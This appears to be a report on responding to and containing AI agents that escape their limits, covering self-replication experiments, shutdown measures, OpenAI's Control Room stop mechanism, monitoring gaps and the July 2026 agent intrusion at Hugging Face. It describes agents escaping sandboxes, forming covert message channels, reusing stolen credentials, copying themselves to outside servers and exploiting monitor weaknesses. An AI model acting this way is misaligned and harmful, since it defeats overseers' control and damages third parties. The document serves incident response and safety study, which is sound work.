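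| Model | Released | Successful runs, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open weights | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open weights | 16 of 48 (33%) |

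The change within the Claude family took only nine months. Qwen3.6-27B did as well as GPT-5.4 while running on a single high-end processor. It also made three copies in a row, on servers in the United States, Finland and India, after one initial instruction. The researchers ended that experiment while the last copy was still fully operational.

These results are less alarming than they look, partly because each target had one simple weakness and no other defences. The researchers also supplied the servers, fitted them with suitable processors and arranged for each copy to find the next target, so the agents never had to locate or pay for hardware. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs. Most importantly, nobody was trying to remove the copies. The experiment suggests that copying, one of the weak steps in UK AISI's results, has become much easier for the best models, but it provides little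 evidence about whether a copy could survive once a server's owner noticed it.

The evidence that models are inclined to replicate themselves is weaker. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that, according to UK AISI, there is "not yet evidence" of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. Researchers have induced attempts, though. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a group of servers, and a 2024 study in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after being told they would be replaced.

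In 2024, METR analyzed "rogue replication", in which agents that have escaped acquire resources and evade shutdown. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of such agents, but gave priority to testing general autonomy instead. This summary is machine-written, so it is a weak source.

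METR's 2026 report studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments in February and March, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security measures. Participation was voluntary, and the companies could redact material or withdraw silently. METR expected the robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, so its finding about their limited robustness may already be out of date.

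Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, they rated the quality of 19 studies and called the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", the lowest rating on their scale, because the two studies they assessed on it point in opposite directions. Their review covers only models available up to mid-2025, before the sharp rise that Air and colleagues measured. They also note that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically, because a responsible experimenter can't release a self-copying agent onto the internet. The lack of real-world demonstrations is therefore only modest evidence that models couldn't replicate autonomously.

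An agent still seems more likely to have a foothold through a stolen password or a script on somebody else's server than through a full copy of a leading developer's model. If responders have found no sign of a large transfer, they should look for a stolen password first. But they should no longer dismiss a full copy as impossible, particularly if the agent runs on a model small enough to fit on one rented server.

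### Cases where local containment fails from the start

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. UK AISI notes that nobody can patch weaknesses in such a model once it is released, because the developer no longer hosts it, and that users can remove its trained refusals with few resources. If the model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can warn people and release a better version but can't recall the old one. Somani and colleagues add that people can use and modify open models with little oversight, which makes problems harder to detect.

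A single operator can still contain some incidents involving an open model. Suppose an insurer runs one as a claims agent, and the agent starts emailing customers without permission. The same weights are on thousands of other computers, but those copies have neither the insurer's keys nor the agent's instructions and memory. They aren't part of the incident, so the insurer can stop its own agent as usual.

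With an open model, the insurer can no longer check for an outside copy by measuring outgoing traffic, because the agent wouldn't need to send the weights. It could send another server a short file of instructions for downloading the model from a public site. In a minority of Air and colleagues' successful runs, agents chose to download the weights from Hugging Face rather than copy them across, although nobody had suggested it. Responders dealing with an open model should therefore look for small transfers to unfamiliar machines as well as large ones.

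Someone who steals a model's weights becomes a second operator whom the developer can't command. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that leaked or stolen weights could significantly undermine a government's ability to respond, and they recommend securing weights before sufficiently capable systems exist. A theft may be easier to manage than a public release if responders learn of it early, because a thief who wants an advantage has a reason to keep the weights private. Responders may then have only a few servers to find, but they lose that chance if the thief publishes the weights.

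A theft also doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is out of control. The thief may control it and use it for crime or espionage, which is mainly a problem for the police and intelligence services. The theft becomes a containment problem if the agent starts to act outside the thief's limits too, and the developer may be the last to find out.

The remaining case is a model that many customers run on their own machines. For example, a vendor might sell a maintenance agent to 500 factories, then send out a faulty update that makes the agent ignore temperature limits. Each factory can stop only its own copy, and the vendor can't stop any of them unless it has built in a remote switch. If 95% of the factories respond on the first day, 25 are still running a dangerous agent that night. The vendor needs something like a product recall, with a current contact list and one clear instruction. A remote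 switch would be faster, but anyone who took it over could halt all 500 factories at once.

Evidence, like control, can be split between organizations. When a vendor hosts an agent that works inside a customer's systems, the vendor has the record of the agent's steps and the customer has the logs of its own accounts and data, as the Mitiga executive observes. Neither can check all five conditions alone, so their contract should require them to share these records during an incident.

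### When responders cannot verify a condition

Responders often won't have time to confirm all five conditions. They should then distinguish "we found no copy" from "no copy could have left". A search of the operator's cloud accounts can support only the first statement, since a copy may be somewhere else. The traffic check can support the second, but only if all traffic goes through the gateway and the agent can't alter the gateway's records.

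The October guidance addresses one form of this uncertainty by calling for shutdown policies that apply when monitors fail or are tampered with, according to The Vanguard USA. Losing sight of an agent is then itself a reason to stop it. The same approach makes sense for the other conditions. The operator should stop what it can, save the evidence and keep the agent off until somebody has answered the question. It should also ask outsiders for information before asking them for anything disruptive. For example, a storage company can check whether anyone has used a certain key since two in the morning, and the agent probably couldn't edit the company's log.

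People disagree about how far to go beyond this. The main argument for assuming the worst is the same as for choosing the higher grade when in doubt. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that pausing every similar agent for a day costs $200,000, while missing an outside copy costs $50 million. If the pause would prevent that loss, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a copy is above 0.4%, and few responders could confidently put the chance below that in the first hour. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may not work once an AI system has gained significant control over resources. Published tests describe older models, and the one responders face may be considerably more capable.

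The argument against assuming the worst case is that it is almost impossible to disprove. No search can show that an agent has left nothing anywhere, so an operator that insisted on certainty would never restart anything. Repeated false alarms also do harm. If AI companies had made emergency requests to every large cloud provider after every incident they disclosed in 2026, the providers might have started to treat the requests as routine. Uuk and colleagues favour sustained investment in better evidence over dismissal or short-term alarm, though their advice is for regulators rather than for people in the middle of an incident.

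As with grading, the case for assuming the worst is convincing only when the steps it leads to are easy to reverse. Responders can also limit the assumption to the condition they haven't verified. If they can't tell whether the agent copied a customer's password, they should act as though it did and have the issuer cancel it, but that uncertainty is no reason to assume the model's weights were copied too.

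When logs are missing, responders can still calculate the most data that could have left. Suppose the gateway's logs are missing for 40 minutes and the network connection can carry at most 100 megabits per second. No more than 30 gigabytes could have left during the gap, so a full copy of a 500-gigabyte model could not have left. With a connection a hundred times faster, the whole file could have left in under seven minutes, and the operator should start calling cloud providers.

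## Stopping an incident inside the operator's own systems

To stop an agent, an operator can take six local measures: deny it inference, cut outgoing network access, cancel credentials, isolate machines, halt related runs, or shut down the whole facility. A run is one job, such as a training session or an evaluation, in which a model works through a set of tasks. An operator that needs outside help should still use these measures on everything it controls, because that leaves fewer copies of the agent and fewer credentials for other organisations to deal with.

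### Six measures, from the narrowest to the widest

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves running | Main cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny inference | New decisions by the agent | Scripts and programs it has already started | The job's unfinished work | The model still produces output for that job |
| Cut outgoing network access | Contact with outside systems | The agent's activity inside, and anything it has already sent out | Other jobs lose their downloads and outside services | New outgoing traffic, or repeated attempts to find another route |
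| Cancel credentials | Use of accounts the operator controls | Keys from other issuers, and some sessions that are already open | Every program that shares the key stops working | Activity under a cancelled key or an unfamiliar account |
| Isolate machines | Spread to neighbouring machines | Programs on the isolated machines | Other work on the same machines | The same activity on a machine outside the isolated group |
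| Halt related runs | The same fault in similar jobs | Jobs that nobody recognised as related | Days or weeks of research | The same kind of alert from a job that is still running |
| Shut the facility | Everything on the site | Copies and scripts at other sites | All work there, including customers' services | Activity in the logs of other sites |

Operators usually deny inference first because it takes effect quickly whatever the agent is doing, and staff can reverse it with little loss if the alarm proves false. If a single agent has misbehaved, the duty officer may only need to refuse requests from its job. If agents in several jobs may be working together, it is safer to refuse requests from every job that uses the model and then let the unaffected ones resume.

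Staff should then cut network access within the same minute. A script that the agent has already started can run without the operator's model, and could even query another company's. Staff should make the cut at the gateway that carries all outgoing traffic, because the agent may be able to undo a change on its own machine.

Attempts to get round a block are a useful warning. In an account of models that work on long tasks, OpenAI described an internal model that was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to publish them on GitHub. It took an hour to find a way out of its sandbox, the sealed environment it worked in. Earlier models were less persistent. A monitor that counts refused connections as well as successful ones might have given staff much of that hour to respond.

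Cancelling credentials can take longer because staff first need to know which ones the agent holds. They may also hesitate if many other programs use the same credentials. The Mitiga executive's article in TechRadar recommends giving every agent its own narrow, short-lived credential, which makes cancelling it much less disruptive.

NIST's report on its May workshop also called for more attention to "authorization-scoped containment", according to ExecutiveGov. This means limiting an agent by its permissions rather than by the machine it runs on. For example, if an agent that processes invoices starts making odd payments, the operator could revoke its payment permission on every system at once but still let it read invoices. This works well when responders are confident they know which permission to revoke.

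An isolated machine stays on but can't communicate with other machines. Keeping it on preserves the contents of its memory, which investigators would lose if staff cut the power. But isolation only works if nothing can communicate across the barrier. When OpenAI used AI agents to test its own research systems in September, the agents moved between systems and found ways to communicate across the boundaries meant to separate them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

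Halting related runs, meaning those that share a model, an environment or a credential with the one that went wrong, delays much more work. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results, were still on hold in mid-August, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also said it would keep a significant number of jobs paused until it had moved them to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment research. That order is reasonable, but a safety test can involve the same capable model with fewer safeguards, so these jobs need the same checks as any other.

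OpenAI's August pause was far less drastic than shutting down a facility. A shutdown makes sense when responders no longer trust the software that manages the machines, for instance because an agent has gained administrator rights and nobody knows which machines are clean. A shutdown command sent through that software might do nothing, so staff need a way to cut the power by hand. The procedure also has to cover the batteries and generators that take over when a datacentre's mains supply fails.

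### The training run of 20 September 2026

A later incident at OpenAI shows that a training run can continue for hours after a monitor flags it. The company was training a model on search tasks, using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. On 20 September, an agent found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert, and a human reviewer acknowledged it. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically at that point, but it didn't. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

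NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the missing automatic stop led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". One plausible reading is that staff assumed the run was allowed because it was continuing. If so, the automatic stop was worse than having none, because a reviewer who expects one may take its absence to mean that an alert isn't serious, while a reviewer who knows that nothing will happen automatically has to act on the alert.

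The known harm was slight because the agent was only trying to finish its search task. But two and a half hours is nearly as long as the agent in Air and colleagues' experiment took to make three working copies on outside servers.

Before the run, OpenAI had prepared a safety case, a reasoned argument that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI later said the case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Only the second assumption was correct. Neither covered what happens after detection, when most of the known delay occurred.

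OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. It would end the pause only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also added two independent layers of blocking, either of which would have prevented the agent's access.

The company decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised what the agent did. A penalty makes a behaviour less likely in later attempts but doesn't stop the attempt in progress, so an operator can't count a well-designed reward as a containment measure.

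### How Control Room stops a job

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for tracking and stopping jobs on its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as connected to every research job that uses inference, and able to halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explain the procedure:

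1. A researcher starts a job. The job's code asks Control Room for an identifier and links the job to an approved safety case.
2. Control Room records the job and returns the identifier.
3. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier with its request to the inference engine, the software that runs the model on the processors.
4. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If it does, the model produces its output.
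5. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system sends Control Room a stop order with the identifier, and Control Room marks the job as stopped.
6. The job's code keeps running and can ask for more output, but Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses the request.

OpenAI put the stop in the inference engines because many researchers write the code for their own jobs and change it often, which makes job code a poor place for a critical safeguard. The engines are more uniform, and every request has to go through them. Even if an agent altered its own job's code, it couldn't get another answer from the model once Control Room had marked the job as stopped.

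The 35-second delay comes from a cache, which stores recent answers so that a system doesn't have to request them every time. OpenAI uses one because of the huge number of requests. Because of the cache, an engine can apparently keep using a permission for a short time after Control Room has withdrawn it. The company is working to reduce the delay to zero. To illustrate with invented numbers, an agent that acts once every five seconds could take seven more actions in that time, and a training job with 1,000 such agents could take 7,000.

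If the Control Room service itself fails, the engines refuse every request. This "fail-closed" design prevents an agent or an attacker from keeping a job going by disabling Control Room. In November this mode covered research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest of its research within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. However, a fault in this one service can halt the company's research. That risk is worth taking for experiments but would be harder to justify for a model that hospitals rely on.

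Control Room's 35 seconds begin only when it receives a stop order, so they exclude the time taken to detect an incident and decide to stop it. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, according to the technology site tbreak. If an alert took the full 30 minutes and a stop order followed at once, the agent would have 30 minutes and 35 seconds to act before it was stopped. Eliminating the 35 seconds would shorten that time by less than 2%, while halving the detection time would save 15 minutes.

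In September, though, the known delay came after the alert. Control Room would have removed most of it if the monitor had sent the stop order itself. The Insider reports that monitors can do this, but it is unclear which alerts still wait for a person. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often it has used Control Room to end jobs or how many of those stops were responses to false alarms.

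Stopping a job also doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending messages. The job's code keeps running, so it may still carry out commands the model produced before the stop. Control Room can't block requests to another company's model, or to a copy of the weights on somebody else's servers. It could have cut off the agent in the September run, but not the outside chatbot that was answering the agent's questions. OpenAI says it continually checks its own infrastructure for models running outside Control Room.

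Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have published a test of Control Room. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for a six-person Apollo team to spend four months inside OpenAI. The team will examine whether models try to subvert control mechanisms and whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable, but the reliability of the stop mechanism is not among the four areas listed for study.

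### How much of the traffic monitors could see

Control Room can stop a job only if a person or a monitor triggers it, so its usefulness depends on how much of the agents' activity the monitors cover. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) provides the best outside evidence. Rein and Kaufman, one from METR and the other from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents for misaligned behaviour from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They had access to the company's code and internal documents and to the monitors' prompts and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, mainly on what fraction of agents' inference the system monitored and whether agents could disable or subvert it.

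CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that about 75% to 94% of the activity of OpenAI's internal agents was eligible for monitoring, counting only models at least as strong as GPT-5.5. The monitors therefore could not examine the other 6% to 25%. They may also fail to recognise problems in the traffic they do examine, so the eligible share is a generous measure of what they catch.

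The estimate's wide range is also a concern. Two specialists with unusual access could only place the gap between one part in seventeen and one part in four. This may mean that OpenAI had no exact record of what its own agents were doing. If so, it would have struggled to confirm that it had stopped every copy in an incident.

Rein and Kaufman also found several weaknesses in the monitoring. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their recent actions from monitoring, and two settings could have switched off monitoring for new agents. OpenAI has since said it fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked the fixes.

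These findings describe the system as it was on or before 21 July, and OpenAI has expanded its monitoring since then. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in August the company extended monitoring to all training and evaluation with tools for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above, and to all inference with Astra, a stronger model that was unreleased at the time. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used for the inference being watched, so a company that runs such agents on 1,000 processors would need roughly 200 more. That is a large overhead, but a stop mechanism is of little use without monitoring.

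### The ten federal practices

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA makes monitoring and shutdown part of a longer process. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describe ten practices in five stages. The table combines their accounts with those of The Vanguard USA and the Russian technology site iXBT.

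| Stage | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Give agents only the access their tasks need, and use each environment once where possible. Restrict the ways an agent could restart itself or regain access. Build tools for blocking and terminating agents. Hold drills, score severity and bring in outside auditors. Assess the risks before each run. |
| Detect | Define what each agent may do. Plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its bounds. Monitor the model, its harness (the software that connects it to its tools), the host machine and the network. Attack the monitors to test them. |
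| Respond | Follow shutdown policies written in advance. Isolate affected systems, revoke credentials and rebuild. Preserve evidence and find the root cause. |
| Recover | Test the return to normal operation beforehand. Confirm that containment works before restarting agents. Record decisions and remaining risks. |
| Report | Notify affected organisations and the authorities as required, and share lessons with the public where appropriate. |

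The shutdown policies should cover three situations: unintended activity by an agent, a failure of the controls, and a monitor that is out of service or has been tampered with. The September run involved the first two. If OpenAI had had a clear rule that either was enough for a shutdown, the reviewer wouldn't have needed to judge how serious the agent's behaviour was or wonder why the automatic stop hadn't worked.

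The agencies advise operators to preserve the model weights and the environment as evidence, as far as an investigation needs them. This matters more for AI than for ordinary software because a model can behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident by running the model again. Training also changes the weights continually, so the version that exists an hour later differs slightly from the one involved in the incident. The operator should save the version closest to the incident, together with the agent's instructions, memory and logs.

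Rebuilding an affected machine destroys the evidence on it, so staff should disconnect the machine and copy its contents first. Saved model weights need strict protection, since they are a working copy of a model that has already exceeded its limits.

The guidance also tells operators to look for the root cause, not just repair the weakness the agent used. In September, that weakness was the gap in the network restrictions. A full investigation would also have to explain why the automatic stop failed, because the next agent might find a different gap.

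The Mitiga executive criticises the guidance for leaving identity, meaning the accounts and tokens through which an agent acts, out of its list of things to monitor. This seems to be a real omission, because an operator that watches only the model, harness, machine and network could miss an agent's use of a valid token from somewhere else. He also wants companies to keep audit logs for longer. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days couldn't have investigated an incident like the false police tip, which went unnoticed for 72 days.

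iXBT observes that the document contains no fundamentally new methods and mostly combines existing practices into one checklist. That is a fair description, but the September incident suggests that a laboratory can have advanced monitoring and still lack a reliable way to act on it. A checklist is a sensible remedy for that kind of problem.

### Correcting models that customers already use

Stopping an experiment mainly affects researchers. Withdrawing a model from customers may also interrupt a pharmacy's orders or a bank's fraud checks, so developers need milder options. O'Brien, Ee and Williams proposed a range of them in *Deployment Corrections* (2023), written when most people used language models as chatbots. From the narrowest to the most drastic, a developer can:

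- restrict or block particular users
- limit how often users can call the model
- remove or reduce a capability or feature, such as access to a tool
- prohibit certain uses, such as high-stakes ones
- shut the model down for everyone

Suppose a model working as a customer service agent begins issuing refunds without permission. If this happens at one shop with unusual settings, the developer can suspend that shop's access. If it happens at fifty shops, the developer can disable the payment tool everywhere, and the agents can still answer questions. If nobody understands the cause and the model has begun to misuse other tools, the developer should withdraw the model. Customers will lose much less if an older version is ready to replace it.

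O'Brien and colleagues limited their proposal to models that the developer serves through its own systems. They recommended that developers keep control over access to their models, set up dedicated teams for making corrections, and establish with customers beforehand that such corrections are allowed. A developer that skips this last step may lose hours negotiating with its largest customer during an incident.

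These ideas are still useful for agents, but unlike a chatbot, which does nothing between questions, an agent may be halfway through moving money or changing a database when the developer cuts it off. Customers therefore need a way to find the tasks that the agent left incomplete and finish or reverse them.

OpenAI seems to have had better tools for stopping its public products than for stopping its research. Raj reports that the company introduced Control Room in research first because the systems that serve models to customers are more centralised and already had tools for taking a model down. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the company's production safeguards would have detected the July incident as unsafe. This gap matters because research models are often newer and have fewer safeguards than those on sale. It is unclear how long a full withdrawal would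 take, since Raj gives no figure for customers' models to compare with the 35 seconds.

### Restarting after containment

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference with its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the September incident. Before doing so, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found software flaws and configuration errors that let them escape sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company barred internet access when training resumed.

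These were serious checks, but OpenAI both set the conditions for resuming and judged whether it had met them. It also concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a more difficult route could still exist.

The guidance the three agencies published two weeks later advises operators to use AI systems as attackers in tests only where actions outside the test couldn't harm critical systems. That caution seems justified, because OpenAI's testing agents reached the live internet.

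The tests also showed how much an operator's barriers depend on software other people maintain. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its maintainers had corrected the underlying error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. An operator in this position may have to disable the tool or wait for its maintainers to release the fix before safely restarting.

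A restart can cause a new failure even when nothing is wrong with the agents. OpenAI reported an ordinary service disruption in which a circuit breaker had paused part of the system that assigns computing capacity to models. Other programs kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the circuit breaker was released, all the changes took effect together and removed several inference engines from service. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes. If agents' tasks built up in the same way, a restart could set off hundreds of old instructions at once.

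Before restarting, an operator should work through the following list:

1. **Evidence.** Investigators have saved the weights, environment, memory and logs they need.
2. **Cause.** Staff can explain why the agent exceeded its limits and why the controls didn't stop it sooner, and they have fixed both problems.
3. **Remnants.** Staff have rebuilt the affected machines, removed any scripts or accounts the agent left, and replaced every credential it could have read.
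4. **Barriers.** Testers have tried to get out of the repaired environment, and staff have closed the routes they found.
5. **Monitoring.** Monitors and logs cover every job that is about to restart, and a harmless test violation produces an alert.
6. **Shutdown.** The same test violation leads to a stop on the real system. Staff have timed it from the violation to the last output.
7. **Manual stop.** If the automatic stop fails, the duty officer has written authority to end the job at once, without first finding out why it failed.
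8. **Queue.** Staff have reviewed or deleted the tasks and changes that built up during the pause.
9. **Remaining risk.** Somebody has written down what is still uncertain, and senior leaders have accepted it.
10. **Gradual return.** The operator restarts one job with as few tools as possible, watches it for a set period, and only then adds others. If the same behaviour returns, everything related stops again.

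## How the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face was stopped

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI noticed on 19 July that some of its agents were attacking its own systems, and worked out the next day that its agents had also attacked Hugging Face. Both companies have published accounts, and OpenAI let outside investigators read the agents' reasoning, so readers can follow the decisions in unusual detail.

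The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit security flaws. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specific flaw and bring back a string of characters as proof. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards against hacking, to measure the models' full ability, and relied on a sealed environment to contain them. In its own tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model, and some may be impossible.

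Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. None of them was supposed to have internet access, but they could fetch software packages from a shared server that OpenAI ran using a JFrog product. The agents used this server to communicate with each other and to reach the internet.

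### The warnings in May and June

The first known sign was a file that an agent wrote to the package server on 20 April. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a missing file and left a note on the server asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet. OpenAI says an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access around that time.

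OpenAI could have closed the message board then, since it controlled the server and the shared password the agents used. It would also have needed to contact Hugging Face, because on 26 May other agents had used login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally published, and set up a small relay program on its site. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this relay to the July intrusion.

Stopping the runs in May might have achieved more than it seemed at the time. The research model that later drove the attack was still in training while the message board existed, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for improvising channels like it. An operator that lets a training run continue after an incident may therefore be teaching the model to repeat it.

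On 27 June, a security tool alerted staff that something was probing machines on the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Not pausing the run looks like the clearest mistake in the case, though an understandable one, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things. The responders knew which run was responsible and that its agents were outside their limits, and OpenAI could still stop the run, disconnect the server and cancel the password. A pause would have left some test results unfinished, but it would have given the responders time to find that agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before, which they seem not to have discovered.

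### The restart on 7 July

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overwhelmed the package server and it stopped working. The next day, responders investigating the outage found an administrator account that agents had created and programs they had installed. The responders took the server offline, saved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI then rebuilt the server, blocked the route the agents had used to gain administrator rights, and reported the flaw to JFrog. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

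By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again. The earliest run that Wijk and colleagues examined had started about three hours earlier.

The containment on 5 July had worked, but OpenAI lifted it before resolving the incident. OpenAI had repaired one flaw in the server, but the agents soon found another. The model was the same, many of the tasks were still unsolvable, and the agents still shared a server they could communicate through. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or grasp its significance at the time. They apparently treated the incident as a software flaw, although colleagues had already seen agents working together to get round their limits.

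OpenAI also restarted the evaluations with at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. If it had started with a few dozen and checked their network traffic the next morning, it might well have caught the problem while its own staff could still deal with it alone. Keeping the evaluations off for longer would have been even safer and delayed only the research.

### The attack, and a stop that nobody ordered

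The agents set up a new message board on 8 July. The next morning they took control of an outside machine, a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and shared them with the others.

The intruders first extracted internal information from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July and ran their first command there at 16:07. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together).

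Throughout this time, the agents depended on OpenAI for inference. OpenAI's report describes no copying of model weights, so refusing the agents' requests would have stopped them from making new decisions. The programs they had left on Hugging Face's servers would have kept running, but no agent could have sent them commands. OpenAI didn't know there was an attack, so it didn't refuse the requests.

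At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at once, apparently by accident. They included all eleven that the investigators' software had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed the agents, but don't know what it was. Activity then fell considerably, but the remaining agents went on to join Hugging Face's private network and copy four of its private code repositories, and at least one new coordinator was active on 13 July. Responders who stop only the agents that seem to be in charge should therefore expect others to continue.

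Hugging Face ended the intrusion on 13 July. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a language model that sorts its security alerts had helped link several warning signs. Staff closed the way in, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. They also got Modal to lock the agents out of a Modal customer's application. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC, after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

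The agents kept running after their access was cancelled. One of them concluded that Hugging Face's service must be overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Hugging Face could protect its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop the agents.

The commercial AI models that Hugging Face first tried to use to analyse the attack refused to help, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident. Because most of the attack happened over a weekend, it also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

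### Why the counts differ

The published figures for the size of the incident range from dozens to over a million because they measure different things.

| What was counted | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Agents launched | At least tens of thousands | All agents in the large ExploitGym experiments that OpenAI started from 7 July |
| Agents on the message board | About 1,200 | Agents that used the main board between 8 and 13 July |
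| Agents in the attack | About 700 | Agents on the board that took part in attacking Hugging Face |
| Messages and files | Over 70,000 | Separate items that agents posted on the main board |
| Entries on the board | About 1.2 million | The same material before investigators reassembled files that agents had split into pieces |
| Actions | About 17,600 | Individual steps that Hugging Face recovered from the agents' logs |
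| Workers reached | 41 | Units of Hugging Face's dataset-processing system on which agents ran code |

The actions and the messages come from different records. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that it reconstructed the actions from logs on an outside machine the agents had used. It could not see the discussions on OpenAI's package server. Hugging Face also sorted the 17,600 actions into about 6,280 groups, so both figures describe the same activity. A worker isn't necessarily a separate physical server.

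Reports of the duration vary too. Hugging Face's record runs from 9 to 13 July, about four and a half days, but the agents didn't enter its production systems until the third day. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face later corrected its wording on this point.

None of these numbers measures how many organisations had to act. All seven hundred agents ran on one operator's systems, and the 41 workers belonged to one victim.

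### How OpenAI discovered its part

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and said it had informed the police. It knew that AI agents were responsible, but not which model they used. OpenAI contacted it on 17 July, as a customer wanting to know whether its own data was affected. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July.)

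The two companies were therefore talking before OpenAI knew it had anything to investigate. Hugging Face found the network name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation, but it is unclear whether it had done so by 17 July. If it had, and the two companies had compared technical evidence that day, OpenAI could have begun stopping its agents two days earlier.

On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server. The new agents used these to regain administrator control, and moved from there into OpenAI's cloud systems. A monitoring tool reported unusual account activity at 12:03 UTC. By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for nearly six days, and nothing in the alert indicated that it had happened.

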